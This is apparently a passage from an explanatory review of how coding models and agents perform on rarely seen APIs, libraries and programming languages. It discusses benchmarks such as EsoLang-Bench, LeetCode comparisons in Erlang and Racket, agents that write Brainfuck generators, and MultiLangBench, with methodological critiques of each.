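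One of MulaRec's mistakes shows how a common answer can displace a rare one. The program needed `String.copyValueOf`, which had 47 examples in the data, but MulaRec suggested the ordinary way of creating a string, which had 5,046. Zhou and colleagues also tried training methods that give more weight to rare or difficult examples, but these apparently didn't make up for having so few examples. The methods raised tail accuracy on the security job by at most 3.8 points, and the only one they could apply to the other two jobs made the results worse.

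### New and changing libraries in 2025 and 2026

Models newer than GPT-4o have been trained on libraries that used to be unfamiliar. *To See is Not to Master* points out that researchers were still testing "private library" skills on TorchData, which had been public since December 2021. Its own tests use two libraries first released in 2024, which will also become familiar as newer models train on them.

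One way around this is to quiz each model on the libraries before testing its code. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, chose 12 little-known Python libraries and gave models 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about each, such as which method filters rows in Daft. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 10.5% right on average, compared with 91.5% for the very popular library NumPy. It also wrote correct code more often for the libraries it scored higher on (rank correlation 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings). All 12 libraries came out before Qwen3's training data ended, so the model could have learned them, but it probably had too little code to learn from.

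GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, were familiar with most of these libraries. Only Surya, a computer vision library, and Tracecat, a security library, were unfamiliar to both. Even when the prompt included ten passages of the library's source code, selected by a search, GPT-5.5 passed 55.3% of the tests on Surya and 38.4% on Tracecat. Opus 4.8 passed 57.5% and 42.1%.

Documentation search didn't make unfamiliar libraries easy for these models, at least when they had to answer in one shot. It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, because Kadam didn't run the two models on the libraries they knew. Tracecat may simply be hard to use, since a smaller model trained specifically on it scored only 46.8%, its second-lowest score on the 12 libraries. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

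The kind of documentation matters too. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on Python functions that had appeared or changed after December 2023. It kept only tasks that a model had failed three times without help, so the starting scores were close to zero by design. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 67.2% of the tasks with usage examples in the prompt, 43.0% with the function's name and arguments, and 71.4% with everything together. Names and arguments worked much better in CloudAPIBench, probably because that test only checks whether the arguments fit, while *NovelAPIBench* runs the whole program.

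Older work also suggests that examples help. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of 1,017 APIs from less common Python libraries, in which removing code examples from the documentation cut accuracy from 66–82% to 22–39%. For domain-specific languages, Microsoft recommends three to five well-commented examples, and reports that models still made things up even with a file containing the language's full grammar. An employee who wants the port-checking plug-in would probably get better results by pasting in a few of the company's existing plug-ins than by describing the API in prose.

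Examples can mislead when a function has changed, because they may not show the change. Liu and colleagues found that adding the list of arguments to the examples raised scores by about 10 points for changed functions but by less than 1 point for new ones. They also found that searching for the documentation lowered the score from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on 960 tasks where the search found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than when it received only that function's complete documentation.

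Some knowledge about a popular library can also be rare, because each version may work slightly differently. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1% on functions that had changed, appeared or disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%. These gaps are much smaller than those in CloudAPIBench, but the libraries are among the most widely used in Python.

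In one of the tests, models had to fill in a missing call in real code. Describing the function without naming it raised accuracy by 10–20 points. Descriptions hardly helped in CloudAPIBench, but they helped here because the code alone often didn't show what the programmer wanted. Stating the library's version made no measurable difference. A version number can't help a model that hasn't learned which functions and arguments belong to which version. When models chose the wrong function, it tended to be a frequently used one that exists in most versions.

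Cipollone and colleagues didn't let the models search documentation or run code, and they argue that agents would have some of the same trouble. An outdated or second-best call may run without error, so nothing would prompt the agent to look up a better one. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

### Is frequency really the cause?

Counting how often an API appears in public code is better than guessing how common it was in the training data. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025), for example, found that each open model did well on some web APIs and badly on others. It attributed this to how common each API probably was in the training data, but didn't measure that. Even with counts, the differences could have other explanations.

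For most of these models, counts from The Stack v2 only approximate how often an API appeared in the training data. But StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, and its three models show the same steep drop as the others. The counts are rough because Jain and colleagues matched functions by name, and two services may use the same name for different functions. Random errors of this kind would tend to shrink the measured difference between common and rare APIs, so they are unlikely to have produced a 55-point gap.

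Rare APIs may also be newer. Age doesn't fully compete with frequency as an explanation, because a function released after a model was trained appears zero times in its training data. Age matters more for predicting how later models will do. If a function is rare only because it is new, they will probably learn it as people start to use it, but a function that hardly anybody needs may stay rare.

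The most serious alternative explanation is that models fail on rare APIs because those APIs are more complex. The researchers tried to control for this by spreading the number of required arguments evenly within each class, though rare functions could still have longer or odder names. The documentation experiment is better evidence against this explanation, because StarCoder2-3B made valid calls on at least 69% of the rare tasks once it had the names and arguments, up from 12%. If the calls had been too complex for the model, this information would not have helped so much.

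None of these studies changed how often an API appeared in a model's pretraining data and then measured the effect, as researchers did for trivia by deleting documents and training a new model. The closest evidence is a comparison in Kadam's results. Qwen3-32B filled in only 4.0% of the blanks for MCP Python, a library for connecting AI models to other software, and 6.5% for Tracecat. MCP Python then became much more prominent, and GPT-5.5 filled in 81.5% of its blanks but only 22.5% of Tracecat's. A general improvement in models should have helped with both libraries, so most of the difference probably comes from exposure. But the comparison covers only the names of functions, because Kadam didn't test whether GPT-5.5 could write working programs with MCP Python.

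## The same problems in common and rare programming languages

A rare API call may also be harder to write than a common one, so frequency counts can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. Another approach is to give a model the same problem in several programming languages. If the model can sort a list in Python but not in another language, the failure must have something to do with that language.

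A model may do worse in a rare language for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Some languages are awkward for everyone, some compilers reject mistakes that other languages let through, and a problem written for Python may not translate well. The comparison measures familiarity only if these factors are equal across languages, which they rarely are. In the tests below, models mostly had either one attempt or a few fixed rounds to repair their code.

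### Five languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took this comparison to an extreme by using five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Besides Brainfuck, it used Befunge-98, whose programs are two-dimensional grids that the computer moves around in; Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, whose programs are scripts of plays in which flattering and insulting adjectives stand for numbers.

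In May 2026, GitHub listed 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, about 340 times as many as were tagged as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as were tagged as Shakespeare. Many owners don't tag their repositories, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

The test has 80 short problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program must print exactly the right output for six inputs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each language.

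Sharma and Chopra then gave these four models and o4-mini the same problems in the esoteric languages, using five prompting methods. Every method included a manual for the language. One added nothing else, and another added three worked examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times. In one, the model saw its program's actual and expected output for each input. In the other two, a separate model call criticised the code that another call had written. The table shows the best model's score for each language.

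| Language | Tagged repositories | Manual only | Three examples | Up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The highest score was 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it was given its own errors. Adding a separate critic didn't improve on that score. All nine problems were among the easiest 20, and no model solved a harder one in any of the five languages.

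Worked examples made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but their table shows a smaller one, from 26 solutions in 2,000 attempts without examples to 31 with them. According to their appendix, the examples were problems from the test, so a model that copied all three should have scored 3.8% in every language. The main text says that the examples didn't give away any solutions, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. Sharma and Chopra contrast their result with an earlier test of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model trained on Python can probably interpret much of a Pyth example, but Python is little help with Brainfuck.

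It is also unclear which models produced these scores. An earlier version of the paper gives the same figures for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, the predecessors of three of the models listed. The contrast with Python is large whichever generation produced the scores, but they aren't a reliable guide to GPT-5.4 in particular.

### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

One of the easy problems is to read two whole numbers, separated by a space, and print their sum. In Python, this takes two lines:

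```
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a + b)
```

Brainfuck has a row of memory cells, all starting at zero, and a pointer to the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character, and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the commands inside them until the current cell is zero. Sharma and Chopra give this as one model's first attempt:

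```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second, moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, and prints the result. It runs but doesn't solve the problem, because computers store characters as code numbers. Given "5 7", it adds the code for "5" (53) to the code for the space (32) and prints character 85, a capital U.

A slightly longer program skips the space and subtracts 48, because the code for each digit is 48 more than the digit itself:

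```
,>,,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

Given "3 4", this program correctly prints 7. It fails on "5 7" because the answer has two digits. The test also includes negative numbers and a sum of 1,000. One program that passed all six tests was 24,500 characters long, according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). A shorter solution may exist, but the example shows how much extra work the language can create.

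### Code that doesn't parse and code that runs but is wrong

The type of failure varied among the esoteric languages. Every Whitespace program and 88–95% of Unlambda programs failed to parse, so they never ran because they broke the language's syntax rules. In Brainfuck, only 12–20% failed that way, while 55–65% ran but gave the wrong answer, like the program that printed U. Sharma and Chopra think models have seen enough Brainfuck to learn its syntax but not to reason in it, and too little Whitespace or Unlambda to learn even the syntax.

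The repository counts don't fit this explanation very well. Most Befunge-98 programs also parsed, even though Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace. The counts could be misleading, since some repositories tagged "whitespace" may be tools for tidying ordinary text. A simpler explanation for Brainfuck is that its syntax is very hard to get wrong. The interpreter, the program that runs the code, ignores every character except the eight commands, so any text with matched square brackets is a valid program.

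The zero for Whitespace may partly reflect an unusually strict test. Models often added visible text, such as an introduction or formatting marks, even when instructed not to. Sharma and Chopra say that Whitespace normally ignores visible characters, but that the interpreter rejected programs containing them. A more tolerant interpreter might have accepted a few answers, if the spaces and tabs among the visible text formed a correct program.

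### Rare languages that are also hard

Esoteric languages are hard for people too, often by design, so low scores in them don't show that rarity is the cause. Sharma and Chopra argue in an appendix that difficulty alone doesn't explain scores this low. They point out that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open research problems, and that models do well in moderately rare languages such as Rust.

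The first part of this reply doesn't address the objection. Adding two numbers isn't too hard for GPT-5.4, but doing it in Brainfuck requires a lot of bookkeeping, and skill at mathematical proofs may not help much with that. The comparison with Rust is more relevant. But Rust's designers intended it for practical work, so Brainfuck is much harder to use than Rust as well as rarer.

Sharma and Chopra also concede much of the objection in their main text. They say the test is hard for models because training data is lacking and because the languages' syntax is deliberately exotic, and that the syntax is the more important reason.

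They don't report human scores. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages using the same manuals as the models, which shows that the manuals contain enough information. But that author could run each program and keep correcting it, whereas the models had at most five revisions. Sharma and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 solved 98.8–100% of the problems in each of four languages when it worked as an agent that could run code freely.

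For weaker agents, a language's difficulty seems to have mattered more than its rarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace but only 5.0% in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has 16 times as many repositories.

Sharma and Chopra accept that their results can't prove that rarity causes the gap between Python and the esoteric languages. To test this, they suggest inventing a small language with syntax as complex as a known language's, and varying how much of it a model sees in training. Without such an experiment, the gap is best treated as the combined effect of rarity and difficulty.

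### Erlang, Racket and LeetCode

Languages designed for practical use make a fairer comparison. Erlang came out of the telephone industry and Racket is popular in teaching, and neither is awkward in the way Brainfuck is. Fei Gu, Liang and colleagues compared them with seven languages that are more popular in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025). The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer. The researchers suspect that assistants work best in popular languages and so make them even more popular.

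One study asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, in each of nine languages. It submitted every answer once to the site's automatic judge. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models. A language's popularity is measured by the number of its GitHub repositories that more than 100 users have starred (bookmarked).

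| Language | Repositories with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.81% | 67.92% | 37.00% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.69% | 64.50% | 38.63% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.38% | 68.65% | 32.55% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.81% | 68.65% | 30.22% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.82% | 50.22% | 33.15% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.78% | 58.59% | 21.65% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.24% | 51.81% | 2.19% |
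| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.31% | 1.26% | 0% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.82% | 17.10% | 3.25% |

DeepSeek-V3's scores depended little on a language's popularity until the language was very rare. The model scored only 3 points lower in Go than in Python, though Go has about a quarter as many repositories. In Erlang, which has less than 1% as many repositories as Python, it scored 55 points lower. This roughly fits the idea that learning has a threshold, but two languages at the rare end are too few to show where the threshold lies or how sharp it is.

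The disadvantage grew with the difficulty of the problem. DeepSeek-V3 solved 55% as many easy problems in Erlang as in Python, 25% as many medium ones and 8% as many hard ones. As with Whitespace, many failures in the rare languages came from code that broke the language's rules. Of Gemini-2.5-Flash's 3,011 Erlang answers, 2,824 didn't compile.

### Possible faults in the LeetCode test

Some of the failures look more like a fault in the test than a lack of skill. Gemini-2.5-Flash produced 744 answers in C++ and 739 in Java that didn't compile, and 726 in Python and 781 in JavaScript that hit runtime errors. The Python and JavaScript results contain no compile errors, so a malformed program in those languages would probably count as a runtime error. A capable model would be unlikely to write broken code about a quarter of the time in four such different and well-known languages.

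A mistake in how the researchers prompted the models or prepared the code could explain this gap. LeetCode runs an answer by calling a function with a particular name, given in the site's starter code. The prompt code in the paper's appendix uses each problem's title and description but doesn't appear to use the starter code, so the models may have had to guess the name. They would probably guess better in Python than in Erlang, because public LeetCode solutions are much more common in Python. Frequency would still explain the gap, but part of it would come from how common LeetCode solutions are in each language rather than how common the language itself is.

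The zero scores in Erlang are suspicious too. Both Qwen3-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash failed all 3,011 problems, including 765 easy ones. The same formatting mistake in every answer could have caused this.

Gu and colleagues also give two accounts of how they chose their problems. They say in one place that they collected LeetCode's free problems, and in another that they deliberately chose new ones from 2025. The first account is more plausible for a set of this size. If it is correct, the training data probably contained solutions to many of the problems, especially in popular languages, so some of Python's advantage could come from contamination.

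Their summary figures contain errors as well. They say that DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.8 points higher on average in the five most popular languages than in the other four, but the scores in their table give a difference of 28 points. They also report gaps of up to 95 points on hard problems, although the top models solved at most 63% of those problems in popular languages.

A fault that affected all nine languages equally wouldn't create a gap of 55 points, so the models were probably at a disadvantage in rare languages. The size of that disadvantage is uncertain, and it may not last. The agents in *Longtail-SWE*, which used models from 2026, did well on real Erlang projects, where they also had existing code to learn from.

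### Popular and niche frameworks

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on frameworks, which are ready-made structures for building applications. They used three commercial assistants, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a to-do list and a library system. They built each application in six "stacks", or combinations of frameworks. When something failed, the experimenter pasted the error message into the chat and gave no other help.

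Most of the applications worked in three of the stacks (Vue with Spring Boot, React with Express, and Django), often within one to three attempts. Applications built with Svelte and FastAPI or with SolidJS and Actix failed far more often, and many needed more than five attempts or never worked.

The popularity of a web framework is hard to measure. FastAPI has slightly more GitHub stars than Django, at 89,400 to 85,000, but Django, which is much older, has at least 100,000 questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow, compared with a little over 20,000 for FastAPI. The amount of accumulated code and discussion may be a better guide to how common a framework is in a model's training data than current enthusiasm.

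The researchers compared three stacks on each of eight further tasks. Mainstream stacks typically took one or two rounds of correction, intermediate ones two or three, and niche ones often 5–10. These figures suggest that a niche stack takes the user several times as much effort, but the labels are confusing. In the text, option A is the mainstream stack and option C is the niche one, but in the appendix's task of building an API gateway (a program that passes requests on to other services), option A is Rust with Axum and option C is Python with FastAPI.

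Rust's strict compiler also rejects many mistakes that Python would let through. A Rust project can therefore need more rounds of correction than a Python project of the same quality, and some of the Python project's mistakes may remain uncorrected.

Gu and colleagues also report that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even when other tools suited the task better. These eight tasks can't show this preference, because the prompts specified which stack to use.

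### When the less popular language does better

In *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes do better in less popular languages. They started with a Python test of object-oriented programming, a style that organises programs into units called classes, and translated 267 of its tasks into five other languages. They rated Python and Java as high-frequency languages, C++ and JavaScript as medium, and C# and PHP as low. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the 14 models they tested, passed 30.46% of the tasks in PHP but only 7.39% in Java.

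Wang and colleagues discuss this result using a stricter score that also checks whether the program has the class and function names the user asked for. On that score, PHP led by only 2.35% to 2.05%, a difference of less than one task, so the ordinary pass rate is better evidence that the more popular language can do worse.

GPT-4o mini's ordinary pass rates suggest why. It scored 58.85% in Python, 57.63% in PHP and 52.36% in JavaScript, but only 23.05% in C++, 21.72% in C# and 16.98% in Java. Programmers generally have to declare the type of data each variable holds in the last three languages, but not in the first three. A task written for Python may not mention types, so a model writing Java might have to guess whether the test will supply an array or another kind of list, and a wrong guess can stop the program from compiling. Type errors and mismatched function calls were among the main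 errors in C++, which fits this explanation.

Worked examples helped much more in this test than they did with esoteric languages, raising Qwen2.5-14B's strict score in Java from 2.05% to 10.62%. The model probably already knew Java, so it could learn the test's conventions from a few examples. With Brainfuck, it would have had to learn the language itself from the examples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't rise with a language's popularity, but their test supports this only among fairly common languages. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites and is "low-frequency" only compared with languages such as Python and Java. Similarly, in the LeetCode test, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Go than in JavaScript, and its scores fell sharply only in Erlang and Racket.

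## Agents that can run code, and training aimed at rare languages

An agent can run its Brainfuck program, see a capital U where the sum should be, and look for the mistake. If models do badly in rare languages because they know too little about them, trial and error should teach them some of what they lack. Developers can also add practice in a rare language to a model's post-training. Both methods can greatly narrow the gap in performance between common and rare languages, but only under certain conditions.

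### Brainfuck with unlimited practice runs

Sharma and colleagues turned EsoLang-Bench into a test for agents. They kept the 80 problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare, and dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Three of the six agents ran Claude models in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenCode, a third-party harness.

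Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs on inputs it chose, as many times as needed. It could also submit a program to six hidden tests up to three times per problem. After each submission, it was told how many tests had passed, but was not shown the tests themselves. To solve a problem, a single submission had to pass all six.

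GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck, taken from this study and from Sharma and Chopra's earlier one, changed enormously with the way it worked.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One reply, with a manual | 2 (2.5%) |
| Up to five revisions | 5 (6.2%) |
| As an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 (36.2%) |
| As an agent, free to write a program that generates the Brainfuck | 79 (98.8%) |

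As an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern, solving 27 problems when it wrote Brainfuck directly and 64 when it could use a generator. Both agents came up with the idea of using a generator without any suggestion in the instructions.

### A program that writes the program

Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming. To add two numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

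A generator helps because Brainfuck has no names for anything. To add the contents of cell 4 to cell 0, a programmer has to write `[<<<<+>>>>-]` and get the number of arrows exactly right. If the programmer later needs an extra cell in between, every such group of arrows has to change. A Python program can do the counting instead, as in this simplified example:

```
code = ""
here = 0                 # the cell the pointer is on

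def go(cell):            # take the pointer to a cell
    global code, here
    code += ">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell)
    here = cell

def move(a, b):          # add cell a to cell b, emptying a
    global code
    go(a); code += "["
    go(b); code += "+"
    go(a); code += "-]"
```

The instruction `move(4, 0)` takes the pointer to cell 4 and then writes `[<<<<+>>>>-]`. Whoever writes the generator can think about which cell holds each value, without ever typing `<` or `>`.

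An agent can then build larger functions out of small ones. A Brainfuck cell holds only the numbers 0 to 255, so a sum of 1,000 doesn't fit in one. Opus 4.6 got around this by storing each decimal digit in its own cell, with another cell for the sign. Once it had worked out and tested these routines, it could reuse them in later problems, where the remaining work was much like writing ordinary Python with a small home-made library.

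The generator turns a rare task into a common one. Very little public code is in Brainfuck, but programs that write other programs are common, including compilers and the templates behind many web pages. The agent needs to know what Brainfuck's eight commands do, which the instructions explained, and can rely on its knowledge of Python for nearly everything else.

The approach also worked with generators in other languages. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 79 in Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust, compared with 64 in Python. These models are very familiar with all three languages, so a better test of the explanation would be to make an agent write its generators in Erlang or Racket. If familiarity with the generator's language matters, the scores should fall.

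The generator also makes the task easier for a reason unrelated to training data. Hardly anyone could type 24,500 characters of Brainfuck without a mistake, however much of it they had read, and a human expert would probably write a generator too. The rise from 29 problems to 79 therefore reflects both less tedious bookkeeping and the switch to a familiar language, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

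The figure of 29 may also be a little low. To stop the agents from using generators, Sharma and colleagues took away their command shell and any other tool that could run one. Programmers use a shell for many other things, such as trying a program on dozens of inputs at once, so the agents may have lost other useful abilities too.

### Other differences between the two studies

The rise from 2 problems to 79 may not be due entirely to tools, because the studies differed in other ways. The agents could reuse files from earlier problems, whereas the one-shot models started each problem afresh. The agents were also told that they had unlimited time and had to use all three submissions before giving up. Their guide to Brainfuck included ready-made patterns for copying and adding cells, and a warning that digits arrive as character codes, which is the detail overlooked in the program that printed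 a capital U. The one-shot models had a manual too, so the guide may not have been much of an advantage.

The agents had less help with testing than the models in the earlier study, which could see the correct output for each test input when revising a program. The agents never saw the hidden tests and had to write their own. Sharma and colleagues found that these tests often missed unusual cases.

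Whitespace shows how misleading a direct comparison can be. No model solved any Whitespace problems in the earlier study, but three of the six agents solved all 80, and even Kimi K2.5, the weakest, solved 25. Format probably explains part of the change, because even a model that knew the language perfectly could have failed the earlier test and passed this one. The earlier interpreter rejected any program containing visible text, whereas the agents' interpreter, according to their guide, ignores such text. The agents could also use a script to write the exact spaces and tabs to a file, which matters because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt Whitespace programs.

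It is also unclear whether the earlier scores came from GPT-5.4 or its predecessor. The comparisons within the agent study are more reliable, and repeat sessions gave similar results. When Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to OpenCode, each solved at most two fewer problems in either Brainfuck or Befunge-98, so the harness made little difference for these two models.

### Why the same tools didn't help every agent

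All six agents had an interpreter and unlimited runs, but in Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 problems, GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 solved 4 each. The last three did about as well as the best model in the earlier study did without an interpreter of its own.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether more runs would help by limiting the Claude agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per problem, or setting no limit. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 solved very few problems at any setting. Opus 4.6 solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as much output as Sonnet 4.6, because it found a reusable method earlier.

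One possible explanation is that the weaker agents did not come up with the idea of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving them written advice, based on Opus 4.6's sessions, to build a generator from reusable parts and test each part. In another version, the agents also got a small library of working code for assigning cells, doing arithmetic on decimal digits and printing numbers, along with a Befunge-98 simulator. The library contained no finished solutions or test answers.

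| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice hardly helped, so not knowing the trick can't have been the main problem. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98, where Opus 4.6 had solved 64. Sonnet 4.6 could evidently use the library but not build it, while Haiku 4.5 could do neither.

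Sharma and colleagues drew the library from sessions on these same 80 problems, so it contained the routines the problems needed. Many of the easier problems mostly involve reading, adding and printing numbers. A library made for one set of problems may not help as much with a different set.

Written help worked much better in CloudAPIBench, where including a function's name and arguments in the prompt more than doubled the share of valid calls. This is probably because a model that doesn't know a function's name can copy it from the prompt and be nearly finished, while a model told to "build a generator" still has nearly all the work to do. This suggests that a tested set of helper functions for a company's internal language would help a mid-range agent more than a page of tips.

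### Six agents that look alike in Python

The same six agents score almost equally on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, in which they must fix reported problems in widely used Python projects. Sharma and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and LiveCodeBench v6 (programming-contest problems).

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Four esoteric languages |
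|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |
| Best minus worst | 6.6 points | 33.3 points | 43.5 points | 88.4 points |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4 mini by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests Python, and by 67 points on the esoteric languages. Someone who chose between them using only the Python scores would not have known about the larger gap.

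The gap between best and worst depends heavily on single agents. On LiveCodeBench, five of the six were within about 3 points of each other and Haiku 4.5 was far behind. Kimi K2.5's place at the bottom of the esoteric list is doubtful, because the appendix lists the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier Kimi model. Without Kimi, the gap would still be 75 points on the esoteric languages and 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

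Sharma and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar languages reveal differences between agents that familiar tests hide. That describes these scores correctly, but the scores don't show that unfamiliarity alone separated the agents. Whitespace is also very rare, and Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all solved every problem in it. The largest gaps were in languages where it is hard to keep track of what a program is doing, so a sufficiently hard test in Python might separate the same agents.

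### Making practice problems in a rare language

After a session, an agent loses whatever it worked out, unless it saved the result in a file. Training can make the improvement permanent, and it doesn't necessarily require much existing code in the rare language.

Automatically graded practice is easy to extend to a new language if the grader checks only a program's output. To improve a model's Fortran, for example, a developer can take thousands of problems written for Python, have the model solve them in Fortran, then compile and run its solutions. The developer can use the same problems and answers for Lua or any other language they can run.

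In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) took this approach because they saw post-training as a bottleneck, in addition to the shortage of pretraining data. Each new language seemed to need its own datasets and testing software, so they built one training environment for all languages and used it to improve small open models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran.

A model learns from this kind of training only if some of its attempts succeed, and in the one-shot tests nearly every attempt at Unlambda failed. To train a model on Unlambda, a developer would have to begin with easier problems or first show the model some correct programs. The five languages in *Agnostics* are all in practical use and have enough public code for some of a model's early attempts to succeed.

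Training on the language's own code can also work. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* describes models specialised for Pharo, a small language descended from Smalltalk. They were substantially better at completing Pharo code than the models they started from, and also beat much larger models trained on code in general. Relevant training can therefore matter more than a large difference in size, at least for code completion, which means continuing what a programmer has begun to type. The result doesn't show that the models could write a whole Pharo application.

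Other work has tried to get similar gains without retraining. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compared having a model search for relevant material, work as an agent, call outside tools and revise code after feedback. Tool calling was particularly effective. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* reports that University of Southern California researchers developed a technique that let GPT-5 improve its own skills in Idris, a language with little training data.

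### A database engine in 20 languages

In October 2026, OpenAI published two tests for languages that are important to industry but scarce in public code. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* names COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic as examples. OpenAI says it did the work in response to developers and business customers who had found that coding models often struggle with these languages.

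In MultiLangBench, a model must build a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. SQLite is a small database program that runs inside many phones, browsers and other applications. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.77% on the test and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.39%.

Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, describes the newer model's figure as an average test pass rate, so it isn't directly comparable to the esoteric-language scores, where a program that failed one test in six counted as a failure. A database engine that passes 87% of its tests is impressive, but it might still lose data.

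The average is also a poor guide to performance in any one language. GPT-6 Astra would get the same figure whether it passed about 87% of the tests in every language or all of them in 17 languages and 16% in the other three. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank whose systems are written in COBOL.

A gain of 60 points shows that poor results in these languages needn't last, but it doesn't show why they improved. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on many more tasks in rare languages. Or the model may have become better at large projects in general, which would help here because a database engine is hard to build even in Python. Scores for both models on the same task in Python would help separate these explanations. If GPT-5.6 Sol had already done well in Python, most of the gain in COBOL or Fortran would have to come from handling the language better.

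The parts of a database engine also depend on each other, so test scores can exaggerate progress. An engine that can't create a table fails every test that begins by creating one, however good the rest of its code is. A model that fixes a few faults like this could raise its score by tens of points at once.

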